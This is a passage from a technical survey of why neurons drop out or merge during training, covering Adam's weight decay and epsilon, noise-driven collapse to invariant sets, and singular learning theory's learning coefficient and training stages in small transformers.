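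One cause of pruning is coupled weight decay, which adds λw to the gradient before Adam computes its averages. Suppose λ is 0.001 and a weight is 0.5, so the decay term is 0.0005. A gradient of −0.01 outweighs this term, and the weight grows. If the gradient is only −0.0001, the sum is +0.0004, which Adam scales up to a full step towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weight falls to 0.1 in about 400 steps, at which point the decay term and the gradient cancel. AdamW applies the decay separately, so in this example the decay would take only 0.0000005 off the weight at each step, while the weak gradient would still produce a full step upwards.

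AdamW loses this advantage when √v falls far below ε. With a steady gradient of size 10⁻¹¹ and an ε of 10⁻⁸, the gradient moves the weight by only a thousandth of the usual step, while decay acts at full strength. If λ is 1, the gradient and decay balance at a weight of 0.001, compared with about 1 for a gradient well above ε. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) reports that √v was no larger than ε for roughly 40–71% of the embedding entries in a 20-million-parameter language model with an ε of 10⁻⁶. This result does not show that any neurons became inactive.

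Decay can also act through a gain, a trainable number that multiplies a neuron's input, usually in a normalisation layer. As the gain shrinks, the gradient that reaches the neuron's incoming weights shrinks too.

### Equalising the gradients

To test whether weak gradients cause neurons to drop out, the researchers trained networks on addition modulo 31, using Adam with coupled decay. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Every update used all the training pairs, so there was no batch noise. The researchers measured how many first-layer neurons were in use from the length a of each neuron's vector of outgoing weights:

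participation ratio = (Σa)² / (n Σa²)

Multiplying the participation ratio by the number of neurons, n, gives an effective count. For example, four neurons with lengths 1, 1, 1 and 0 have a participation ratio of 9/12, or 0.75, and an effective count of 3.

Ordinary training left an effective count of about 154, with 84 neurons nearly unused. A neuron was nearly unused if its outgoing weight vector was less than a tenth of the layer's average length. The researchers then rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights to the layer's average size, without changing its direction. The effective count rose to 254, and no neuron was nearly unused. Training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, the same change raised the effective count from 332 to 2,046.

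Both kinds of network used the Fourier algorithm for modular addition. A combination of sines and cosines fitted to their outputs on the training pairs classified every new pair correctly. But the equalised networks relied on more frequencies. With only the six strongest frequencies kept, accuracy was 86% in the ordinary networks and 69% in the equalised ones.

Outgoing weights can misrepresent a neuron's importance, because doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. The researchers therefore removed each neuron in turn and measured how much the correct answer's score changed. The participation ratio of these effects rose from 0.42 to 0.80, so the computation itself had spread across more neurons.

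A neuron's gradient depends partly on its outgoing weights, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. To remove this dependence, the researchers assigned gradient sizes to neurons at random and kept the assignment fixed. A set of sizes with a participation ratio of 0.80 produced a circuit with a ratio of 0.82. When they took the unequal sizes from ordinary training and reassigned them at every step, the circuit's ratio was 0.99. A neuron apparently drops out of the circuit only if its gradient stays weak for a long time.

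A simple linear model suggests why small initial differences can last. Two neurons each have one incoming and one outgoing weight, and a neuron's contribution is the product of its two weights. Training brings the sum of the two contributions to 1. Both weights start at 0.01 in one neuron and 0.02 in the other. Under ordinary gradient descent, each weight grows in proportion to its size, so the contributions keep their ratio of 1 to 4 and end at 0.2 and 0.8. With equalised gradients, all the weights grow by the same amount, and the contributions end at about 0.49 and 0.51.

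The researchers then checked whether the gradient's absolute size matters or only its size relative to the competing term. The table gives the participation ratio for each case:

| Competing term | Ordinary training | Gradients equalised | Only the competing term rescaled | Both rescaled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled decay | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Adam's ε, in a transformer | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
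| Decay of the gain | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

Rescaling both together changes the gradient but keeps its ratio to the competing term. For coupled decay and the gain, the circuit stayed concentrated, so the outcome depends on the ratio. For ε, rescaling removed only about half of the effect, so the ratio only partly explains it. The gain experiment also required changes to the outgoing weights, because equalising the incoming gradients alone had no effect.

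### Comparing optimisers

Many optimisers rescale gradients, but over different groups of weights. When the researchers gave several neurons one shared scaling factor, the participation ratio stayed near 0.60 for groups of eight or more. It was 0.70 for groups of four and 0.75 for pairs, and reached 0.99 only when each neuron had its own factor. They then compared nine optimisers on the same task:

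| Optimiser | What it rescales together | Test accuracy | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | each weight | 99.8% | 0.60 |
| RMSProp | each weight | 99.2% | 0.47 |
| Lion | each weight (sign only) | 98.5% | 0.54 |
| Adafactor | each weight, approximately | 99.1% | 0.52 |
| LAMB | each weight, then each layer | 99.5% | 0.54 |
| LARS | each layer | 96.7% | 0.61 |
| Muon | each weight matrix | 99.9% | 0.52 |
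| Shampoo | each weight matrix | 98.6% | 0.56 |
| Nero | each neuron | 98.5% | 0.99 |

Nero may have kept the whole layer in use because it scales each neuron separately, or because it was the only optimiser in the comparison without weight decay. Adam-mini also scales each neuron separately, but it includes the coupled decay in what it scales, and its participation ratio was 0.59. This fits the condition that the gradient must increase relative to the decay.

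The same condition held in a 30-million-parameter language model trained on short stories. With Adam and coupled decay, 24% of MLP neurons ended up nearly unused. Balancing each neuron's decay against its gradient reduced this to 1.3% and slightly improved the loss on held-out text. AdamW left 0.9% nearly unused and had the lowest loss. Language models trained with AdamW should therefore lose few neurons entirely in this way. A neuron could still stop contributing to one circuit while remaining in use in others, and counting the nearly unused neurons in a layer would not detect this.

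### When the circuit becomes concentrated

In the ordinary networks, the participation ratio was at least 0.997 at epoch 100, when they had just fitted the training pairs. It fell to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time test accuracy reached 95%, at epochs 1,250 to 1,500. It changed by at most 0.05 over the rest of the 20,000 epochs.

This timing counts against a general rule that networks first generalise with a wide circuit and prune it later. At epoch 100 these networks had only memorised, so the neurons that faded were not yet part of a working general circuit. That circuit was already concentrated by the time the networks got most new pairs right. Other quantities can still change later. In the transformers Mehendale and Chopra studied, most of the second fall in weight-matrix rank came after generalisation, and Pythia's agreement circuit lost most of its neurons after the model had learned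 the task.

The researchers also reorganised a circuit long after the network had generalised. They trained ordinary networks for 20,000 epochs, then began to equalise the gradients. The participation ratio rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. In the opposite experiment, they stopped equalising the gradients, and the ratio fell from 0.99 to 0.72 over 30,000 epochs and was still falling. With the update rule fixed, the circuit's size stayed nearly constant for 200,000 epochs. Its size thus depends on the current update rule, and late pruning can occur if that rule changes.

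### Costs and benefits of unused neurons

Concentrated circuits were easier to compress and quicker to adapt to subtraction, but more fragile:

| Test | Concentrated | Spread out | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy while deleting 0–80% of neurons at random | 67% | 77% | |
| Most damaging neurons removed before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 | |
| Share of neurons removable, least used first, with accuracy at 90% or more | 62% | 20% | |
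| Epochs to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Epochs to learn multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

The nearly unused neurons explain much of the faster transfer. Deleting them from the concentrated network increased the time it took to learn subtraction from 652 epochs to 1,204, removing about two-thirds of the network's advantage. Subtraction uses the same frequencies as addition but combines them differently, so a network can use spare neurons for the new combinations. Concentrated circuits had no consistent advantage on tasks that changed only the final relabelling of the answer.

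### Sets that training cannot leave

The deleted neurons in that experiment stayed at zero throughout the new training. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) call such an arrangement an invariant set, meaning that once training enters it, no batch can move the network out. Their two main examples are neurons whose weights and bias are all zero and pairs of identical neurons, both of which also appear in the saddle-to-saddle theory. A zeroed neuron stays at zero if its activation function maps zero to zero, because it then outputs nothing and passes no error back. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) proves a similar result for networks in which each weight is a product of several factors. If all the factors reach zero, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) leaves them there.

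Noise can pull a network towards these sets because the noise weakens as the network approaches them. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the expected weight grows. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.9, so after 50 steps of each kind it has shrunk to about 0.5% of its starting size. Rare runs with very large weights keep the average high.

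For a single parameter θ with an invariant set at zero, Chen and colleagues proved that training is attracted to zero if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

and is not attracted if the sum is negative. L″(0) is the curvature of the loss at zero. D is half the variance that the noise adds per unit of time, and it is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. For example, the loss ¼(θ² − 1.5)² has minima at about ±1.22 and a local maximum at zero, where its curvature is −1.5. If the noise has standard deviation ζ|θ|, then D″(0) is ζ². With ζ = 1 the sum is −1, and simulated runs stayed spread around the minima. With ζ = 2.5 it is about 1.6, and they collapsed to zero even though the loss is higher there.

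This result does not extend directly to a neuron with hundreds of weights. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, show that if noise is equally strong in every direction away from the set, noise alone can trap the network only when there is one such direction. With more directions, the loss gradient or weight decay has to pull the network towards the set. Real gradient noise is uneven, so whether a neuron collapses has to be tested in actual networks.

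### Experiments on deep networks

Chen and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and found large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. But the researchers also used weight decay, which a higher learning rate strengthens at each step, so this result does not isolate the effect of noise. In a better test, they kept the learning rate fixed and added wrong labels at random, which also reduced the number of independent neurons. Changing the batch size had complex effects instead of the simple trend the theory predicts.

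The number of independent neurons kept falling while the learning rate stayed high, even after training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000. Networks that spent longer at the high rate reached higher test accuracy after the researchers lowered the rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise suppresses weak patterns, many of which reflect chance features of the training data, and that the network has less time to learn these patterns after the learning rate falls.

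In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) tested whether gradient noise alone can produce dead neurons, which output zero on every training example. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, updates made only of batch noise killed about as many neurons as ordinary SGD. Plain Gaussian noise killed far fewer, probably because it keeps moving a dead neuron's weights and may revive it, whereas batch noise disappears once the neuron is dead. Higher learning rates and smaller batches both killed more neurons.

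### Neurons that merge

Ramachandran and Sra tested the attraction account in a transformer trained on modular arithmetic with AdamW. They extended the trapping condition to this optimiser and measured it for pairs of MLP neurons. The condition held at 50–62% of checkpoints, and the pairs were moving towards merging on average at 63–74%. Sudden instabilities repeatedly interrupted the process. This is evidence that the neurons were often pulled together but not permanently trapped, with weight decay supplying part of the pull.

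Noise can also prevent neurons from separating after weight decay has brought them together. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, analysed a network with two ReLU neurons, each active on one side of a boundary. If the angle between the neurons' weight vectors is δ, a fraction δ/π of inputs activates exactly one of them. One task drove the neurons together, with weight decay shrinking δ exponentially, and a second task rewarded separating them.

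Training on the exact average gradient separated the neurons after a moderate delay. SGD often failed because only the inputs on which the neurons disagree push them apart, while the others draw them closer. With batch size b, the expected number of such inputs in all later training is about

bδ / (πλη)

With b = 16, λ = 0.05 and η = 0.001, an angle of 0.0001 gives about ten of these inputs, but 0.000001 gives only 0.1, so SGD would probably never sample one. Two merged neurons are therefore harder to reuse than the nearly unused neurons that helped a network learn subtraction.

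### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about how training settings affect the number of neurons lost:

| Change | Weak gradients lose to decay or ε | Noise causes collapse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | no direct effect | fewer lost | Neurons drop out even without batch noise. Image classifiers gave mixed results. |
| Higher learning rate | faster loss, similar final number | more lost | A tenfold increase without batch noise cut the participation ratio only from 0.63 to 0.59. Image classifiers lost more neurons. |
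| AdamW instead of coupled decay | far fewer lost, unless gradients fall below ε | no fixed prediction | The nearly unused share fell from 24% to 0.9% in the small language model. |
| Stronger decay | more lost | more lost, since decay adds an inward pull | Tripling coupled decay cut the participation ratio from 0.61 to 0.53. |

The effect of Adam's ε depends on how weight decay enters the update. With AdamW, a larger ε weakens the gradient's step but not the decay, so more neurons should die. With coupled decay, a larger ε weakens both, so neurons should die more slowly. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that Adam and SGD with momentum produced quite different numbers of dead neurons, and attributed the difference mainly to Adam's settings, including ε.

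The modular-addition networks became concentrated without batch noise, and batch noise alone killed neurons in the digit classifiers, so neither batch noise nor decay alone explains both results. Both processes could operate in a language model, and separating their effects would require training runs that vary batch size and decay independently. The Pythia models do not provide this comparison because they were all trained with the same batch size.

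## Degeneracy as an explanation of reorganisation

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, explains reorganisation by comparing how many good parameter settings surround each solution, rather than by how weight decay and gradient noise act on the weights at every step. If two solutions have similar loss, the theory favours the one with far more nearly equivalent settings around it. Researchers call this abundance degeneracy.

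### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the good settings run out as the standard becomes stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings near a solution whose loss is at most ε above the solution's own. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number, equal to 1 in the simplest cases. If the loss is x² + y², the good settings fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² and y has no effect, they fill a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc 100-fold but the strip only tenfold. A lower coefficient therefore means more degeneracy, and the theory treats it as a sign of a simpler solution.

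In the examples in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a parameter that affects the loss quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, however large the curvature. A parameter that affects the loss only through its fourth power adds 1/4, and an unused parameter adds nothing. The valley in the discussion of training paths, with curvatures of 1,000, 1 and 0, therefore has a λ of 1.

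### Loss against complexity

A Bayesian learner gives every parameter setting a probability, called the posterior, that depends on how well the setting predicts n training samples. The posterior weight of the region around a solution is roughly the integral of exp(−nL(w)). Only settings within about 1/n of the lowest loss in the region contribute much, and they occupy a volume of about n^(−λ). The region's weight is therefore about exp(−nL) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

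F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.001 lower than solution A but a coefficient 50 higher:

| Samples | B's advantage in loss (0.001n) | B's penalty for complexity (50 ln n) | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | A |
| 670,000 | 670 | 671 | about equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | B |

The switch is abrupt. At 680,000 samples these two terms already make B about 5,000 times as probable as A. Because n grows much faster than log n, more data favours more accurate and more complex solutions.

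*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses this trade-off to explain why some transformers lose a general ability. Each prompt contained examples of a linear rule drawn from a fixed set, and the model had to apply the rule to a new input. With a set of intermediate size, the transformers first approximated ridge regression, a standard method that also works for rules outside the set. Later they specialised in the rules they had seen and got worse at others. Ridge regression is the simpler solution but slightly less accurate on the training distribution, and the researchers' estimates of the coefficient supported the proposed trade-off.

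Simplification is harder to predict. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that the free energies of two solutions with the same loss differ by (λ_A − λ_B) log n. With 1,000 samples, a learning coefficient lower by 2 makes a solution a million times as probable. But the simpler solution is then favoured at every sample size, so the loss and complexity terms don't explain why a network would adopt the complex one first. Smaller terms in the free energy, such as the prior probability of each region, could favour the complex solution when data is scarce. Alternatively, training may reach the complex solution sooner for reasons outside the theory. Grokking could be an example, since networks usually memorise faster than they learn the rule. In the same study, the estimated coefficient tracked the onset of generalisation, but this correlation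 doesn't show that degeneracy caused it.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout training in a language model with about 3 million parameters and a regression model with about 50,000. The language model had two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. At each checkpoint w\*, they ran a sampler that takes gradient steps with added noise while a spring-like term pulls it back towards w\*. The estimate is

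λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during sampling − loss at w\*)

where nβ sets how strongly the loss restrains the sampler. If many nearby settings have low loss, the noise does little damage and the estimate is low. For the language model nβ was 21.7, so an average rise of 2 in the loss would give an estimate of about 43.

The theory defines λ only at a local minimum, which a network in the middle of training has usually not reached. The estimates were stable when the pull towards w\* was strong enough, but it is still an open problem why the method works away from a minimum. The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings, so changes between checkpoints are more informative than absolute values.

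Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages at the points where the estimated coefficient levelled off:

| Model and steps | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | learned which token tends to follow which |
| Language, 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | learned common longer sequences and began to use position |
| Language, 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | previous-token heads formed |
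| Language, 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | induction heads formed |
| Language, 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | nothing significant found |
| Regression, 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | learned the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression, 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | learned to use the examples |
| Regression, 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | got worse on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights fell to zero |
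| Regression, 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | the collapse of normalisation weights spread to earlier layers |
| Regression, 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | nothing significant found |

The first four stages in the language model and all five in the regression model appeared in each of five seeds. Measures of curvature detected only one of the four boundaries between stages in the regression model. In the language model, the heads that later became previous-token and induction heads began to read and write in a shared subspace during the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any measurable sign of induction.

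The regression model's late stages most closely resemble pruning. Its learning coefficient lost about a third of its earlier gain while the loss kept falling slightly. Because both terms of the free energy fell, there was no trade-off between them, and the theory's usual account of moving to a more complex solution does not apply. Hoogland and colleagues say these stages still lack a full theory.

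The pruning may have caused the degeneracy here. When many normalisation weights reached zero, the model's output came to depend on a handful of directions in the residual stream, and many other parameters stopped affecting it. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the fall in the coefficient. Levine (2026) gives a simpler case in *Math for AI safety*, where once all the weights leading out of a neuron are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without affecting the loss. Whatever removed the outgoing weights also created the degeneracy. The study by Hoogland and colleagues shows that the coefficient and the network's structure change together, but not which change causes the other.

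### Susceptibilities and the arrangement of heads

The coefficient gives one number for a whole network. To find out how individual heads contribute, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used susceptibilities, a measure that *Structural Inference* (2025) had applied to the same 3-million-parameter language model. A susceptibility describes how one head affects the prediction of one token in its context:

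χ = −Cov(rise in overall loss, token's loss − overall loss)

The covariance is taken over small random changes to the weights, and the first quantity counts only changes to that head. Suppose three changes raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the token's loss by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 more than the overall loss. The covariance is 0.013, so χ is −0.013. Damaging the head raises this token's loss more than the overall loss, which suggests that the head promotes the token. A positive χ suggests that the head suppresses it. χ is related to degeneracy because it approximates how fast the head's own learning coefficient would change if that token became more common in that context.

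The model has 16 heads, so each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. Wang and colleagues mapped the tokens so that those with similar susceptibilities were close together. At step 900, one direction accounted for 98.8% of the variation in susceptibilities, and it mostly reflected whether the heads as a whole promoted or suppressed a token. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit formed, tokens that complete a repeated sequence separated from the others. A second cluster contained spaces that followed other spaces, which suggests that the model had learned to count them, although the researchers did not identify a circuit that does so.

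The map looked much the same in all four seeds, although different heads performed induction in each. Wang and colleagues conclude that the architecture and data largely determine the overall organisation, while chance determines which head does what. One would expect this if many arrangements of heads were about equally good. But comparing separate runs does not show that a single run moves from one arrangement to another. The map can also distort distances. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found interpretable clusters in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, which is still very small by current standards.

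### Redundancy that pruning cannot reach

Degeneracy can take the form of spare parameter directions as well as spare heads or neurons. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) measured how many parameter directions a trained network needs. They ranked directions by how much a small step along each would change the network's outputs. They then rebuilt the network from only the top k directions and recorded the smallest k that restored a chosen level of performance. They call this k the behavioural recovery rank.

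In one experiment, student networks of different widths learned to imitate a fixed teacher network. Each extra neuron added 21 parameters. It also raised the recovery rank by about 10.8 until the student was as wide as the teacher, but by only 1.7 beyond that width, where the added parameters were mostly redundant. On handwritten digits, the rank kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters but remained a small fraction of it.

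Matveev and colleagues then pruned the student networks, using two methods that remove single weights and one that removes whole neurons. Wider students had to keep more parameters, even once they were wider than the teacher. The redundancy therefore lay in combinations of parameters spread across the network, and removing individual weights or neurons could not fully exploit it. Refitting the output layer after pruning recovered much of the difference. The directions themselves are not useful for compression, because each has as many entries as the network has parameters.

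These networks trained without weight decay, so they became degenerate without explicit pressure towards small weights. The result also shows that a network can be highly redundant while most of its neurons remain in use, which counts against a simple link between degeneracy and sparse circuits. Matveev and colleagues measured networks only after training and did not test whether the redundancy leads to reorganisation during training.

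### Whether gradient descent follows the posterior

The main objection to this account is that Watanabe's theorems describe Bayesian learning, while networks learn by gradient descent. A posterior depends on the data and the prior, whereas the result of gradient descent also depends on the initial weights and the length of training. Most grokking experiments use a fixed training set, so the number of samples n and the posterior stay the same while the network first memorises and then generalises.

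Levine considers the link to gradient descent an open problem but notes that gradient descent and Bayesian updating are closer than they seem, since other researchers have derived stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) make a more limited claim in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, proposing that a sudden change during training has a corresponding change in the posterior behind it, though the two changes need not happen at the same time.

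They tested this in a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. The weights for each input can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, and the arrows' tips tend to form regular polygons. A pentagon, which ignores one input, has a loss of 0.069 and a coefficient of 7. A hexagon has a lower loss of 0.048, but its coefficient is higher, at 8.5, because it fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free.

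As the theory predicts, the posterior moved from simpler polygons to more complex ones as the number of samples grew. Gradient descent passed through the same kinds of polygon, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated coefficient. This is the most direct evidence for the link, but the saddle-to-saddle theory also predicts that networks learn increasingly complex solutions, without using a posterior. A better test would use two solutions with equal loss and different coefficients. If networks that started at the more complex solution reliably moved to the simpler one without weight decay, growth from small weights would be a poor explanation.

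Levine suggests comparing the two theories in deep linear networks, where both are easiest to calculate. One obstacle is that the plateaus in these networks lie near saddles. Some directions from a saddle lower the loss, so the volume of settings at least as good as the saddle does not shrink to zero, and the usual definition of λ fails.

### Drift without a preference for simplicity

Degeneracy could also let circuits change when nothing favours the new arrangement over the old one. Suppose two attention heads must together contribute 1 to an output, and each head's contribution is the product of two weights, so the loss is (1 − ab − cd)². The first head might supply 0.9 and the second 0.1, or the reverse, with the same loss. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for every such split, including those where one head supplies everything, because only one independent direction changes the loss. Weight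 decay doesn't favour any of these splits either, since the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 2 for each of them.

The heads could therefore swap roles without the network becoming simpler or more accurate. Such a swap would be neutral drift, by analogy with genetic changes that spread through a population by chance. It still requires weight updates that transfer work from one head to the other. Batch noise does not do this if both heads respond identically to every input, because each batch then raises or lowers their contributions together. Drift becomes possible if the heads respond slightly differently to individual inputs, or if updates for another task weaken one head and the other compensates.

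To tell drift from selection, researchers could copy a checkpoint several times and continue training each copy with the data in a different order:

| Explanation | Loss after the change | Coefficient after the change | Outcome across copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral drift | same | same | no common trend, and some changes reverse |
| Selection for simplicity | same | lower | circuits become simpler in most copies |
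| Selection for accuracy | lower | may rise | circuits become more accurate in most copies |

The comparison should look at properties such as the number of components, because selection could favour a small circuit without favouring particular heads. Drift alone does not explain well why the agreement circuit in Pythia 410M used fewer neurons by the end of training in every seed that had no loss spike. Drift also fits poorly with the heads that became attention sinks, since none of them changed back. It could still explain some of the head turnover, which followed no common pattern across seeds.

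Measuring the coefficient before and after a single head swap would be difficult, because Hoogland and colleagues found that their estimates were noisy late in training. An estimate restricted to the weights of the heads involved might be more sensitive. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment without weight decay, because weight decay can simplify a circuit even if degeneracy has no influence on the course of training.
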